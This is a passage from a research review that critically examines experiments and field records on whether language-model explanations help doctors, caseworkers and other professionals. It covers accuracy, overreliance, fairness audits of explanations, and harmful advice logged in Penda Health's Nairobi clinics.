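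Slightly better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. Xu and colleagues call a participant deferential if she was right only on cases that the AI got right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). But each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions, and someone who couldn't diagnose those cases would also count as deferential. The measure therefore partly reflects skill, which may be why deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw any advice.

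Written explanations seemed to help physicians know when they were right. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.494 with written explanations, compared with 0.084 without AI (p = 0.018 for the difference). Among lay people, written explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong. If physicians do become better calibrated, they could use their doubts to decide when to refer a patient to a dermatologist. However, the reported statistics imply that only about 26 physicians contributed to the 0.494 figure, and a correlation isn't a full test of calibration.

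### Asking for the doctor's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the AI's advice. In half of the conditions, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. In the other half, they saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered the case with the advice hidden.

Whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's advice made no significant difference to their final accuracy. Lay people who answered first did 0.5 points better (p = 0.65), and physicians who answered first did 2 points worse (p = 0.57). Showing the AI's advice first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 points, which wasn't significant. The share rose by 19 points among physicians given written explanations, but the paper's supplement reports no significant difference for them either.

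Xu nevertheless told Columbia DBMI that explanations shown first produced "particularly strong deference" among physicians, and the paper recommends that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The recommendation is sensible as a precaution, but these results don't establish that it works. It may also make the AI less helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software whose suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them early but hardly helped once doctors had formed a hypothesis.

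### Differences between skin tones

Lay people and physicians both made more accurate diagnoses on light skin than on dark skin. Xu and colleagues trained their classifiers to perform similarly on both, and balanced the photographs by skin tone. With AI, the gap in accuracy fell from 3.3 to 1.7 points among lay people and from 4.6 to 2.9 among physicians.

This directly measures distributive fairness, but the change is too uncertain to rely on. Tests of the change itself found nothing significant in either group. Among lay people, the gap was significant before they saw the AI's advice and not significant afterwards, but that doesn't show that the gap shrank. The results also combine all the formats, so any improvement should be attributed to the AI's predictions, not its explanations.

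The benefit may depend on the AI's accuracy. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Groh and others in which an AI with 84% accuracy narrowed the gap among primary care physicians, while one with 47% accuracy widened it. Xu and colleagues' classifier averaged 47.8% on the four main diseases before they selected photographs to bring its accuracy up to 79%. A clinic can't select its patients this way, so the same classifier might widen the gap there.

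### Reconciling the two experiments

| | Radiologists | Primary care physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they saw | Written description and scan | Photograph only |
| What they entered | One diagnosis, in their own words | Three diagnoses, with auto-completion |
| Average experience | 13.6 years | 6 years |
| Accuracy without AI | About 60–68% | 11.5% |
| AI accuracy | 75–80% | About 79% |
| Source of the diagnosis | GPT-4, which also explained it | A separate image classifier |
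| Effect of the written explanation (95% interval) | +7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) | −8.1 points (−20.7 to 4.4) |

(The radiologists' accuracy without AI is an estimate from the other published figures. The last row compares the step-by-step explanation with the short answer for radiologists, and the written explanation with the prediction alone for physicians.)

AI accuracy can't explain the difference, because it was almost the same. Expertise may explain part of it, since the radiologists could solve most of the cases alone and so were better able to recognise sound reasoning, while the physicians rarely knew the answer. It can't be the whole explanation, because lay people also gained more from written explanations than from the prediction alone. But they were choosing between two answers after a tutorial on the signs of melanoma, so they could compare the explanation with a simple list,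 whereas the physicians had to pick from hundreds of diseases.

The material the doctors were given probably mattered too. A radiologist could check many of GPT-4's statements against the written description of the patient, such as whether she had been blind in one eye for years. The physicians had only a photograph, so they had to match words about colour and texture to what they could see. Cohen and colleagues proposed the same reason why explanations helped with law-school questions but not visual puzzles.

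The two results may also conflict less than they appear to, because a true benefit of between about 0.3 and 4.4 points would fall within both experiments' 95% intervals. Spitzer and colleagues would have needed about 140 radiologists in each group, instead of 23 or 24, to detect a benefit of 4 points reliably.

Research on older kinds of explanation doesn't settle whether explanations help professionals. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found 34 studies that explicitly assessed the effect on clinicians' decisions. It classed the effect as positive in 23, mixed in six, absent in four and negative in one. Only six studies assessed safety, and two of those were negative. The count includes methods such as heatmaps, so it is limited evidence about written explanations. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping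 Tool*, an experiment on recognising genetic conditions from faces, one group saw AI predictions and another saw both predictions and heatmaps. Participants found the support useful, especially when it agreed with them, but it had little effect on their performance.

### Written cases, old models and few mistakes

Both experiments used prepared cases, known as vignettes, instead of patients. Someone had already selected the relevant details for the radiologists, while the primary care physicians couldn't ask about symptoms or examine the skin. The doctors also had no other patients waiting and no responsibility for the outcome, and either pressure could change how carefully a doctor reads an explanation.

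The participants also did the work online. Xu and colleagues recruited some of their participants through platforms for medical professionals. Their statistical tables include a category for physicians under 18, so at least one person's details must have been wrong.

These experiments used old models. Spitzer and colleagues ran theirs in late 2025 with a version of GPT-4 from February 2024, and GPT-4V is about the same age. Newer models are right more often, which by itself would favour explanations that encourage people to follow advice. But newer models' explanations for their remaining mistakes may also be more convincing, and doctors who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one. These experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

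The small number of wrong recommendations limits the experiment more than the number of doctors does. GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases with step-by-step explanations and five with short answers, so everything the experiment shows about how radiologists in those groups recover from errors comes from these few cases. Recruiting a thousand more radiologists for the same 20 cases wouldn't show how they respond to other kinds of error.

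### Professionals outside medicine

Outside medicine there are few experiments with working professionals. None of the studies described here randomly assigned professionals to receive the same recommendation with or without a language model's explanation.

The closest experiment outside medicine is a randomised trial with public-benefits caseworkers, which *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions in its discussion of earlier research. A chatbot helped the caseworkers answer factual questions when its own answers were accurate. This agrees with the medical results, but the trial tested whether the chatbot's answers helped, not whether its explanations did.

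Computer security has more research. In a trial that Microsoft ran on its own product, Security Copilot, 149 novice analysts were 7% more accurate and about 26% faster with the assistant, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). The trial provides little evidence about explanations because it compared having the assistant with having no assistant. The participants also knew which group they were in, and the results may not apply to experienced professionals.

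*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes another experiment, with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote by itself often left out critical details or contained errors. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the summaries took less effort and were more readable and consistent. Omissions are particularly dangerous in an explanation because a reader can check a false statement but may have no reason to look for a missing one.

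A tool that explains its output may also go unused. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a study in which security analysts made little use of an explainable AI tool, and the tool didn't improve their accuracy. Overreliance, the opposite problem, was a central concern among the 25 practitioners who took part in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026).

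In fraud detection, lending and law, researchers have mostly judged the text:

- For *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), evaluators scored explanations of 20 alerts about money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move stolen money. One model pointed out more warning signs than the others but was less accurate, a trade-off that only a test of investigators' decisions could settle.
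- *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) discusses a system that automates credit-card fraud investigations. Its developers tested it on 500 investigations but reported no comparison with human analysts.
- In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), loan underwriters preferred explanations from a model trained for the task to those from an untrained version, and rated them higher for clarity and trust.
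- In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), legal experts assessed passages that were supposed to explain predictions about human rights cases. The study didn't test whether the passages would improve a lawyer's decisions.

Research on judges provides a comparison, though it concerns risk scores rather than language models. *Man and machine* (2026), a review, reports that judges in one experiment followed a risk assessment's recommendations 70% of the time. In another study of 62 judges, some made better decisions than the algorithm. They seemed to pick out relevant facts that it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants from another state, although an out-of-state address predicted little. Professional experience therefore doesn't guarantee that overriding an AI will improve the decision.

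The facts a social worker needs may be scattered through years of notes. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study conducted with a Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could trace themes through a family's case but couldn't correctly identify which notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases. A caseworker who relied on such a model's explanation might miss a note that would have changed her mind.

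## Audits and experiments on unfair discrimination

A language model's explanations can affect discrimination in three ways. The model may explain the same decision more fully or more kindly to some groups than to others. The explanation may reveal or hide a bias in the recommendation. And practitioners who read explanations may make fairer or less fair decisions. Good results on one of these are weak evidence of good results on another, because a model could explain every rejection in the same detail and still reject too many women.

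### Two definitions of a fair outcome

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay it. A loan officer approves 90% of the applicants who would repay and 10% of those who wouldn't, whatever their sex.

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 |
| Approved, among those who would not | 4 of 40 | 6 of 60 |
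| All approvals | 58 of 100 | 42 of 100 |

The lender's error rates are equal for men and women. Men and women who would repay have the same 10% chance of being wrongly rejected, and those who would default have the same 10% chance of being wrongly approved. Computer scientists call this equality of odds. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) explains that equality of opportunity is a weaker standard, which covers only the people who would repay.

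Demographic parity instead requires equal approval rates, and the officer fails that standard. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) measures parity as the women's approval rate divided by the men's, which here is 42/58, or 0.72. US anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact.

The officer can't meet both standards without approving and rejecting people more or less at random. To approve 58 women, she would have to include at least 18 who would default. That is 30% of the women who would default, compared with 10% of the men who would. Equal error rates seem the better standard when the records of who repaid are accurate and complete. When the recorded outcome is partly a product of discrimination, as an arrest record may be, equal error rates can preserve the injustice, and parity is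 a useful second check.

### Name swaps and the wording of explanations

Name-swap audits are older than language models. In a 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, cited by Goyal and colleagues, employers called back applicants with White-sounding names more often than applicants with identical résumés and African-American-sounding names. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) applied the method to explanations from five models, using 80 templates about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each template stated the same decision for two people who differed only in a name or another sign of their group, so only the explanations could differ.

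Veldanda compared the 400 pairs of explanations on eight measures of five qualities:

- length, in words and in distinct reasons
- tone, from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive)
- hedging, which counts words such as "might" and "unclear", gives more weight to the more doubtful ones, and divides by the length of the text
- complexity, in school grades of reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary and density of technical terms
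- link to the decision, meaning how much the text changes when the same model has to justify the opposite decision.

The explanations in a pair differed by an average of 29.9 words and two school grades. Veldanda reports statistically significant disparities on all eight measures, with p-values below 10⁻⁶².

These p-values provide almost no evidence of bias. Veldanda took the absolute difference within each pair, which can't be negative, and tested whether it was typically above zero. Pairs of texts pass this test whenever they aren't identical. Any 400 positive numbers give a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁷, roughly what Veldanda reports for several of the measures. The effect sizes have the same problem. They are the average absolute difference divided by its standard deviation, and range from 0.46 to 0.86. If the differences were normally distributed noise around zero, this calculation would give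 about 1.32, which Veldanda would class as a large effect.

The audit needed a baseline from swaps within the same group, such as one White man's name for another's. If those explanations differed by 28 words on average, the change of group would account for only about two of the 29.9 words. This baseline is still necessary when the models run at their least random setting, as Veldanda ran them, because any change in the prompt can alter the text.

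Signed differences are more informative, because random variation tends to cancel out. In this table, a positive number means the first group got more words, more reasons or a more positive tone. Asterisks mark differences significant at the 5% level.

| Comparison | Pairs | Words | Distinct reasons | Tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women and men | 105 | +17.3* | +1.25* | +0.01 |
| Racial minorities and White people | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 | +0.01 |
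| Older and younger people | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 | +0.03 |
| Muslims and Christians | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55* | +0.04 |
| People in more than one minority group and others | 35 | +3.5 | +0.23 | +0.01 |

Women received longer explanations with more reasons, and Muslims received fewer reasons than Christians. There was no clear difference by race. These averages do not show the general pattern Veldanda warns of, in which organisations may be giving minorities shorter and more negative explanations.

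Even the significant results need repeating. Veldanda made 25 signed comparisons and found four significant, when about one would be expected by chance. The religious comparison used only eight templates, each given to five models, so its 40 pairs are far from independent. Nobody asked readers whether the longer explanations were better, and a rejected applicant might prefer one precise reason to five vague ones.

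Qwen3 32B had the largest differences in length, averaging 74.0 words, compared with 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. It sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. This could be discrimination or a technical fault. Veldanda limited each response to 512 tokens (a few hundred words) and removed the model's hidden reasoning before measuring the explanation. If the reasoning counted towards the limit, long reasoning would have left little room for the explanation.

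Veldanda also tried two remedies on the two models with the largest disparities, instructing them either to ignore personal characteristics or to give everybody equally detailed and respectful explanations. Both instructions reduced the disparity in the link to the decision by 78–95%. However, as Veldanda acknowledges, this would also happen if the explanations became equally generic for everyone. For one model, both instructions slightly reduced the disparity in the number of reasons. They had no significant effect on differences in word count, tone, hedging or complexity.

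Veldanda suggests that models acquire these stylistic inequalities in training and that instructions can't remove them. A simpler explanation is that most of the differences were ordinary variation between two texts, which fairness instructions wouldn't reduce. The missing baseline would help decide between these explanations.

### When a patient's group changes the answer

In medicine, treating groups differently may be justified. Sickle-cell disease, for instance, is much more common among Black patients, and a doctor who ignored this would serve them badly. An audit that counts every changed answer as bias will therefore misclassify some medically appropriate answers.

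Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They asked each question once as written and six more times with an opening that described the patient as a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. Purkayastha and colleagues warn that changed answers "are not automatically evidence of unfairness", and they don't report which changes were medically justified.

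The openings could also change the patient's age, as well as race and sex. They made the patient 45 unless the question began with an age in a form the program recognised. One prompt therefore began with "A 45-year-old white male" and then described a 25-year-old woman with double vision. The model had originally chosen an answer that fitted a young adult, but it switched when given this contradictory description. The new age or simple confusion could explain the switch just as well as the patient's race.

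The 20.3% figure also includes some answers that would have changed without a new opening, because the models ran at a setting that makes answers vary between runs. The researchers had each model answer every question ten times, which might have shown how often this happens, but they don't subtract these changes from the figure. The rates for the six models range from 16.0% for MedGemma 27B to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM 8B and average 36%. Each model had the same number of comparisons, so this average should equal the overall rate of 20.3%. At least one set of figures is therefore wrong or measures something else.

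The explanations changed too. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, found signs of stereotyping in 3,128 of the comparisons and classified fewer than 1% of these explanations as clinically dangerous. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the models under test, and no clinician checked its verdicts.

An earlier audit dealt with medical justification more directly. Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, gave GPT-4o 84 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the patient's ethnicity, age or diagnosis. In one pair, a doctor asks whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in severe pain, aged 30 in one version and 90 in the other. Three palliative care physicians judged whether the ideal answers to each pair should differ, and then whether GPT-4o's answers showed bias. In 91% of their ratings, they judged that the ideal answers should be the same.

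The physicians found bias in 26% of their ratings, most often a risk that a patient would go without treatment. But they seldom agreed on which pairs showed bias. At least one of the three found it in 57% of pairs, while a majority found it in only 15%. The true rate could lie anywhere in this range, though even 15% would be worrying in advice about pain relief. Future audits should still ask clinicians first whether the answers ought to differ, because this is the best way to separate bias from medically appropriate differences.

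### Whether explanations reveal a biased model

An explanation can hide a bias by leaving it out, as when a model gave only financial reasons for loan decisions that religion had shifted. Accurate information can also hide bias. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a deliberately absurd model that predicted Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. They randomly assigned 83 people to see its predictions for eight candidates on one of three dashboards, none of which contained text by a language model. The simplest showed the candidate's profile, the prediction and where the model came from. Another added statistics about the model's accuracy. The fullest also added charts of the candidate's grades and the real exam results of similar candidates.

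The additions were correct but useless for detecting the bias. Predicting that everybody would pass would have been 94.8% accurate, so the model's 93.7% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The charts of grades suggested that grades mattered, but the model ignored them. The similar candidates' real results concealed that the model failed every Black man, because most of them had actually passed.

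People with the fullest dashboard agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for everyone else. Their overreliance was also higher (89.3% against 75.3%), and they trusted the model more than people with the simplest dashboard did. Average ratings of racial fairness, on a scale from 1 to 7, were 3.9 with the simplest dashboard and 4.8 with each of the others.

The evidence on perceived fairness is weaker than the evidence on agreement. Correll and colleagues asked about race, gender, bias in general and ethics, and found a significant difference only for race (p = 0.035). But the absolute ratings are still alarming because the model was so unfair. Even with the simplest dashboard, only 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and nobody in any group worked out how the model made its predictions. One extra line showing the prediction for the same candidate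 with a different race would have been more useful than all the charts.

Goyal and colleagues did tell people what their model used. They asked 350 members of the public to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model they had deliberately biased against women. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each detail about the applicant had contributed to the recommendation. One version of the model used gender directly. The other used the applicant's university, which served as a proxy for gender because it could be a women's college.

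People rated the model as less fair when gender appeared in the chart, but a chart showing the college instead made no significant difference to their ratings. Some accepted the model's treatment of the colleges, and one justified a prediction for a graduate of a women's college by writing "The applicant didn't go to a good college". The chart described the model accurately, but readers also needed to know that the college was a proxy for gender.

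### Whether the final decisions become fairer

Noticing the bias didn't make people's decisions fairer. In the first ten applications, Goyal and colleagues' model recommended approving three of five men and two of five women, a parity of 0.67 (the women's approval rate divided by the men's). People's own decisions were fairer, but they approved fewer women when they saw the charts, which lowered their parity whether the model used gender or the university. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's recommendations instead of challenging them.

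Accuracy rose at the same time, but the researchers had invented the applicants' genders and linked them to repayment so that women were late more often, which meant that following the biased model was bound to look accurate. A bank might still see the higher accuracy as an argument for the explanations.

Before a second set of ten applications, the researchers told everyone that the model failed the 80% test. When the model used the university, they also told some participants which colleges were associated with women. These warnings made people who had the charts more willing to approve women. Parity improved significantly when the model used the university, but the improvement was not significant when it used gender. However, people who had both the charts and the warnings made decisions no fairer than people who had neither, so the warnings seem mainly to have reversed the harm from the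 charts.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether the reasons in an explanation affect error rates. They asked 600 people to decide whether short online biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Everyone saw the same recommendations. One group saw no explanation, another saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "faculty", and the third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband".

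| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Recommendations overridden | 40.4% | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| Gender gap, professors mistaken for teachers (points) | 19.3 | 24.1 | 9.7 |
| Gender gap, teachers mistaken for professors (points) | 19.0 | 19.9 | 16.2 |

Highlighting gendered words halved the gap between how often people mistook female and male professors for teachers, but about half of the reduction came from more mistakes about men. The share of male professors mistaken for teachers rose from 21.9% to 26.9%, while the share for women fell from 41.3% to 36.6%. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups.

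The design also ties the gender gap to the number of overrides. The published error rates match the 12 biographies on which the AI followed the stereotype, recommending "teacher" for women and "professor" for men. It was right on six of these. Someone who accepted every recommendation would therefore misclassify all the female professors and none of the male ones, a gap of 100 points. Someone who tossed a coin would on average have no gap at all. For any group of participants:

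average of the two gaps = 100% − 2 × share of recommendations overridden

With gendered words, this gives 100 − 87.0 = 13.0 points, the same as the average of 9.7 and 16.2. Anything that made people reject more recommendations, such as distrust of computers, would have improved the fairness score in the same way. Schoeffer and colleagues recognise that the gap narrowed because people made different errors, not because they got better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* quotes De-Arteaga's conclusion that the explanations don't "lead humans to make better quality decisions or fairer decisions".

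Daish and colleagues got a more hopeful result when they asked 48 people to grant or deny parole alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Unlike Goyal and colleagues' charts, this one described the bias itself. The average difference in a participant's accuracy between Black and White candidates was 26.6 points when participants decided alone, 16.7 with recommendations, and 11.1 when the chart was added.

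The different numbers of decisions could have produced this pattern by themselves. Each participant made 8 decisions unaided, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and the researchers took the absolute size of each participant's gap. Chance creates larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Tossing a coin for every decision would produce average gaps of about 27, 20 and 14 points, slightly larger than the real ones. Daish and colleagues say they ruled out this problem with a simulation, but the arithmetic suggests otherwise. As in Veldanda's audit, the absolute differences needed a baseline for chance, which the researchers could have provided by giving everyone the same number of decisions in each condition.

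None of these experiments used explanations written by a language model. The dermatology experiments did, but their results by skin tone don't separate written explanations from other kinds of support. We therefore don't know whether written explanations make practitioners' decisions fairer than the same recommendations without them.

Schoeffer and colleagues' results give some reason for concern about language-model explanations that cite income and debts but leave out religion. Such explanations resemble the highlighting of job-related words, which made people overlook the stereotype and slightly widened the gender gap. A proper test would need enough applicants from each group to compare errors in the final decisions with and without a written explanation.

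### Professionals overseeing biased recommendations

European law relies heavily on human oversight to prevent discrimination by AI. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this safeguard with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

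The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much borrowed money to return. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well. One group had no AI, another used a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third used an AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Both AIs explained their recommendations by grading each characteristic, for example with two plus signs for high income. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had and that relying on the biased one might lead them to discriminate.

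The professionals followed the biased AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but left some bias by nationality, while the biased AI led them to favour men instead. Their oversight therefore didn't prevent discrimination, even though they had been warned and could see that gender affected the grades.

Even when the AI clearly preferred an applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own prejudices. Their stated preferences affected their choices, but to the same extent with a fair AI, a biased AI or no AI. The experiment tests how people oversee an AI that explains itself, but it can't isolate the effect of the explanation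 because nobody saw a recommendation without grades.

People followed biased recommendations much more closely in the hiring experiment in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). In the example in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants saw two White men, two men from another racial group, and an unqualified fifth candidate. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that the 528 participants chose White and non-White candidates equally often without AI. When a simulated AI was severely biased, they chose the candidates it preferred about 90% of the time.

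The difference between 55% and 90% is probably due to the tasks as well as the people. Wilson and colleagues' participants had no overall preference between the groups, so they may have seen no downside to accepting the AI's choice. The professionals saw candidates who differed in education, income and interview score, and they had their own views on which of these mattered. But Wilson and colleagues also found that people who considered the AI's recommendations poor or unimportant could still follow its bias, so distrust isn't reliable protection.

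Oversight can also work better than this. Kaya (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared candidate lists at the Danish job site Jobindex, where Kaya works. Recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and the fairest came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates themselves. The extra search may have made the difference, since it lets a recruiter add people the AI overlooked. A loan officer who can only accept or reject a recommendation has no such opportunity. Kaya compared ways of working, so the results aren't evidence that explanations help.

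### Perceived fairness as a substitute

Asking people whether a system seems fair is much easier than recording its errors for each group. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites research in which explanations made decisions seem fairer and reduced people's preference for human decision-makers over automated ones. A company could therefore improve its fairness ratings by rewriting its explanations without changing its decisions.

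In the experiment with professors and teachers, Schoeffer and colleagues asked participants to rate statements such as "The AI's procedures are free of bias" from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.53 among people who saw explanations highlighting job-related words and 2.54 among those who saw explanations highlighting gendered words. The two models had made identical recommendations for every man and woman, so the difference in perceived fairness came entirely from what the explanations highlighted.

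Perceived fairness did affect behaviour. People who considered the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who considered it most fair. But they rejected correct and incorrect recommendations alike, so their suspicion didn't help them find the people the AI had misjudged.

The main problem is that people look for gender or race in the reasons, which is a poor way to judge the outcome. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research showing that removing such information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fair results. Leaving out gender can even make a model treat women worse. For example, women tend to reoffend less often than men with the same criminal record, so a risk score that ignores sex will overstate women's risk. An explanation that mentioned sex might offend readers even if using sex made the score more accurate for women.

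Perceptions of fairness still matter, partly because someone who feels unfairly treated may appeal, and the appeal may expose a real mistake. But a rejected applicant sees only her own case, so she cannot learn from a polite, plausible letter that the bank rejects creditworthy women twice as often as creditworthy men. The bank can find out by comparing its loan officers' final decisions with how the loans turned out, although it will never learn whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

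## Time saved and harmful advice in trials and in daily use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose how often the AI would be wrong. Only records of real work can show how often AI gives harmful advice and how often practitioners follow it. The most detailed evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, which has used a language model to check its clinicians' work since 2024.

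### How reviewers grade harm

A reviewer who grades harmful advice has to judge both how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, because a medicine that will probably upset a patient's stomach may be less worrying than one with a small chance of killing her. The reviewer also notes the kind of error. An error of commission recommends something inappropriate, such as opioids for a simple urinary infection. An error of omission leaves out something the patient needs, such as a urine test. If records of the decision exist, the reviewer can also check whether the clinician acted on the advice.

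In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed Penda's records. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents NOHARM, a benchmark for which physicians rated thousands of possible actions in 100 cases.

| | Penda's records | NOHARM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | Minor or major for the AI's advice; mild to life-threatening for risks in the clinician's own notes | Mild, moderate or severe |
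| Likelihood | None, low, moderate or guaranteed, for risks in the clinician's own notes | Part of one rating that weighs expected benefit against expected harm |
| Commission and omission | A list of error types, such as a wrong medicine or a missed diagnosis | Scored separately |
| Whether the clinician acted on the advice | Fully, partly or not at all | The benchmark assumes that someone follows the advice exactly |

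### Harm and benefit in 1,469 records

The first version of Penda's tool was a button in the patient record. It sent the clinician's notes to GPT-4o, which returned comments on possible diagnoses, gaps in the examination, tests and treatment. Most users were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently but aren't physicians. They used the tool in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024. Agweyu and colleagues sampled 1,469 of these consultations from 16 clinics, and Kenyan physicians reviewed the first notes, the AI's response and the final notes.

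| Finding | Records | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety concern in the clinician's first notes | 547 | 37% |
| Hallucination in the AI's response | 50 | 3.4% |
| Actively harmful recommendation by the AI | 115 | 7.8% |
| Harmful recommendation that appeared in the final notes | 67 | 4.6% |
| Risk in the first notes that the AI's advice helped to remove or reduce | 118 | 8.0% |
| Notes that the clinician left unchanged after the advice | 917 | 62% |

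The study's abstract says the risk was fully mitigated in all 118 records, but the results show full mitigation in 67 and partial mitigation in 51. Clinicians adopted 25 of the harmful recommendations fully and 42 partly.

Reviewers counted hallucinations separately from harmful recommendations. In one hallucination, GPT-4o read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also called an oxygen level of 95% abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level. A clinician would notice the first mistake at once. The harmful recommendations were more ordinary, and most often involved an inappropriate medicine (54 cases) or a failure to consider an important diagnosis (37 cases).

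The reviewers judged that 1,455 of the responses agreed entirely or mostly with local guidelines and 14 did not. At least 101 of the 115 harmful responses were therefore among those that agreed, so agreement with guidelines is weak evidence that advice is safe.

In about 80 of every 1,000 consultations, the AI's advice helped to remove or reduce a risk. In about 46, harmful advice from the AI ended up in the final notes. That is a net benefit in about 35 consultations per 1,000, if every case is counted as equally serious. The harm would outweigh the benefit if the average piece of adopted harmful advice did more than about 1.8 times as much damage as the average removed or reduced risk would have done. The reviewers graded the AI's advice and the clinicians' notes on different severity scales, so their grades don't show whether it did.

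Agweyu and colleagues found it worrying that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones. The 22% figure is slightly too low, because it seems to include records in which the AI gave no clear help with the risk. Without those records, clinicians acted on helpful advice in 118 of 480 cases, or 25%.

Inertia, rather than a preference for bad advice, could produce much of this gap. Clinicians usually changed nothing in response to helpful advice, which required a change, whereas harmful advice often required none. When Agweyu and colleagues audited the cases with major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the notes. A clinician who left those notes unchanged counted as adopting the advice. The 58% therefore includes both clinicians whom the AI misled and clinicians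 who had already made the mistake. Schemmer and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start.

The study had no control group, so it can't show what would have happened without the AI. Clinicians chose when to press the button and may have done so in harder cases. Their notes were also unfinished at that point, so if the AI suggested a test that later appeared in the final notes, the clinician may have been about to order it anyway. The grading is uncertain too, because most records had a single reviewer and one reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major safety concerns. Penda's follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

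### Randomised comparisons in the same clinics

In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that runs automatically. Whenever a clinician moves on from an important field in the record, GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green means no concerns, yellow means there is advice the clinician may open, and red produces a warning the clinician must acknowledge.

Penda randomly gave this version to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits. In the main study period, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool and treatment errors 13% less common. The published figures imply that the reviewers found treatment errors in about 57%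 of visits without the tool and still found them in 49% with it.

In the first month, with the tool alone, clinicians often ignored red warnings, and treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be chance. Penda then coached its staff, appointed a champion in each clinic and showed clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. Afterwards, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning dropped to 20%, compared with 40% in the control group, where the AI ran without showing its output. A hospital that installed the software without these measures might get only the first month's result.

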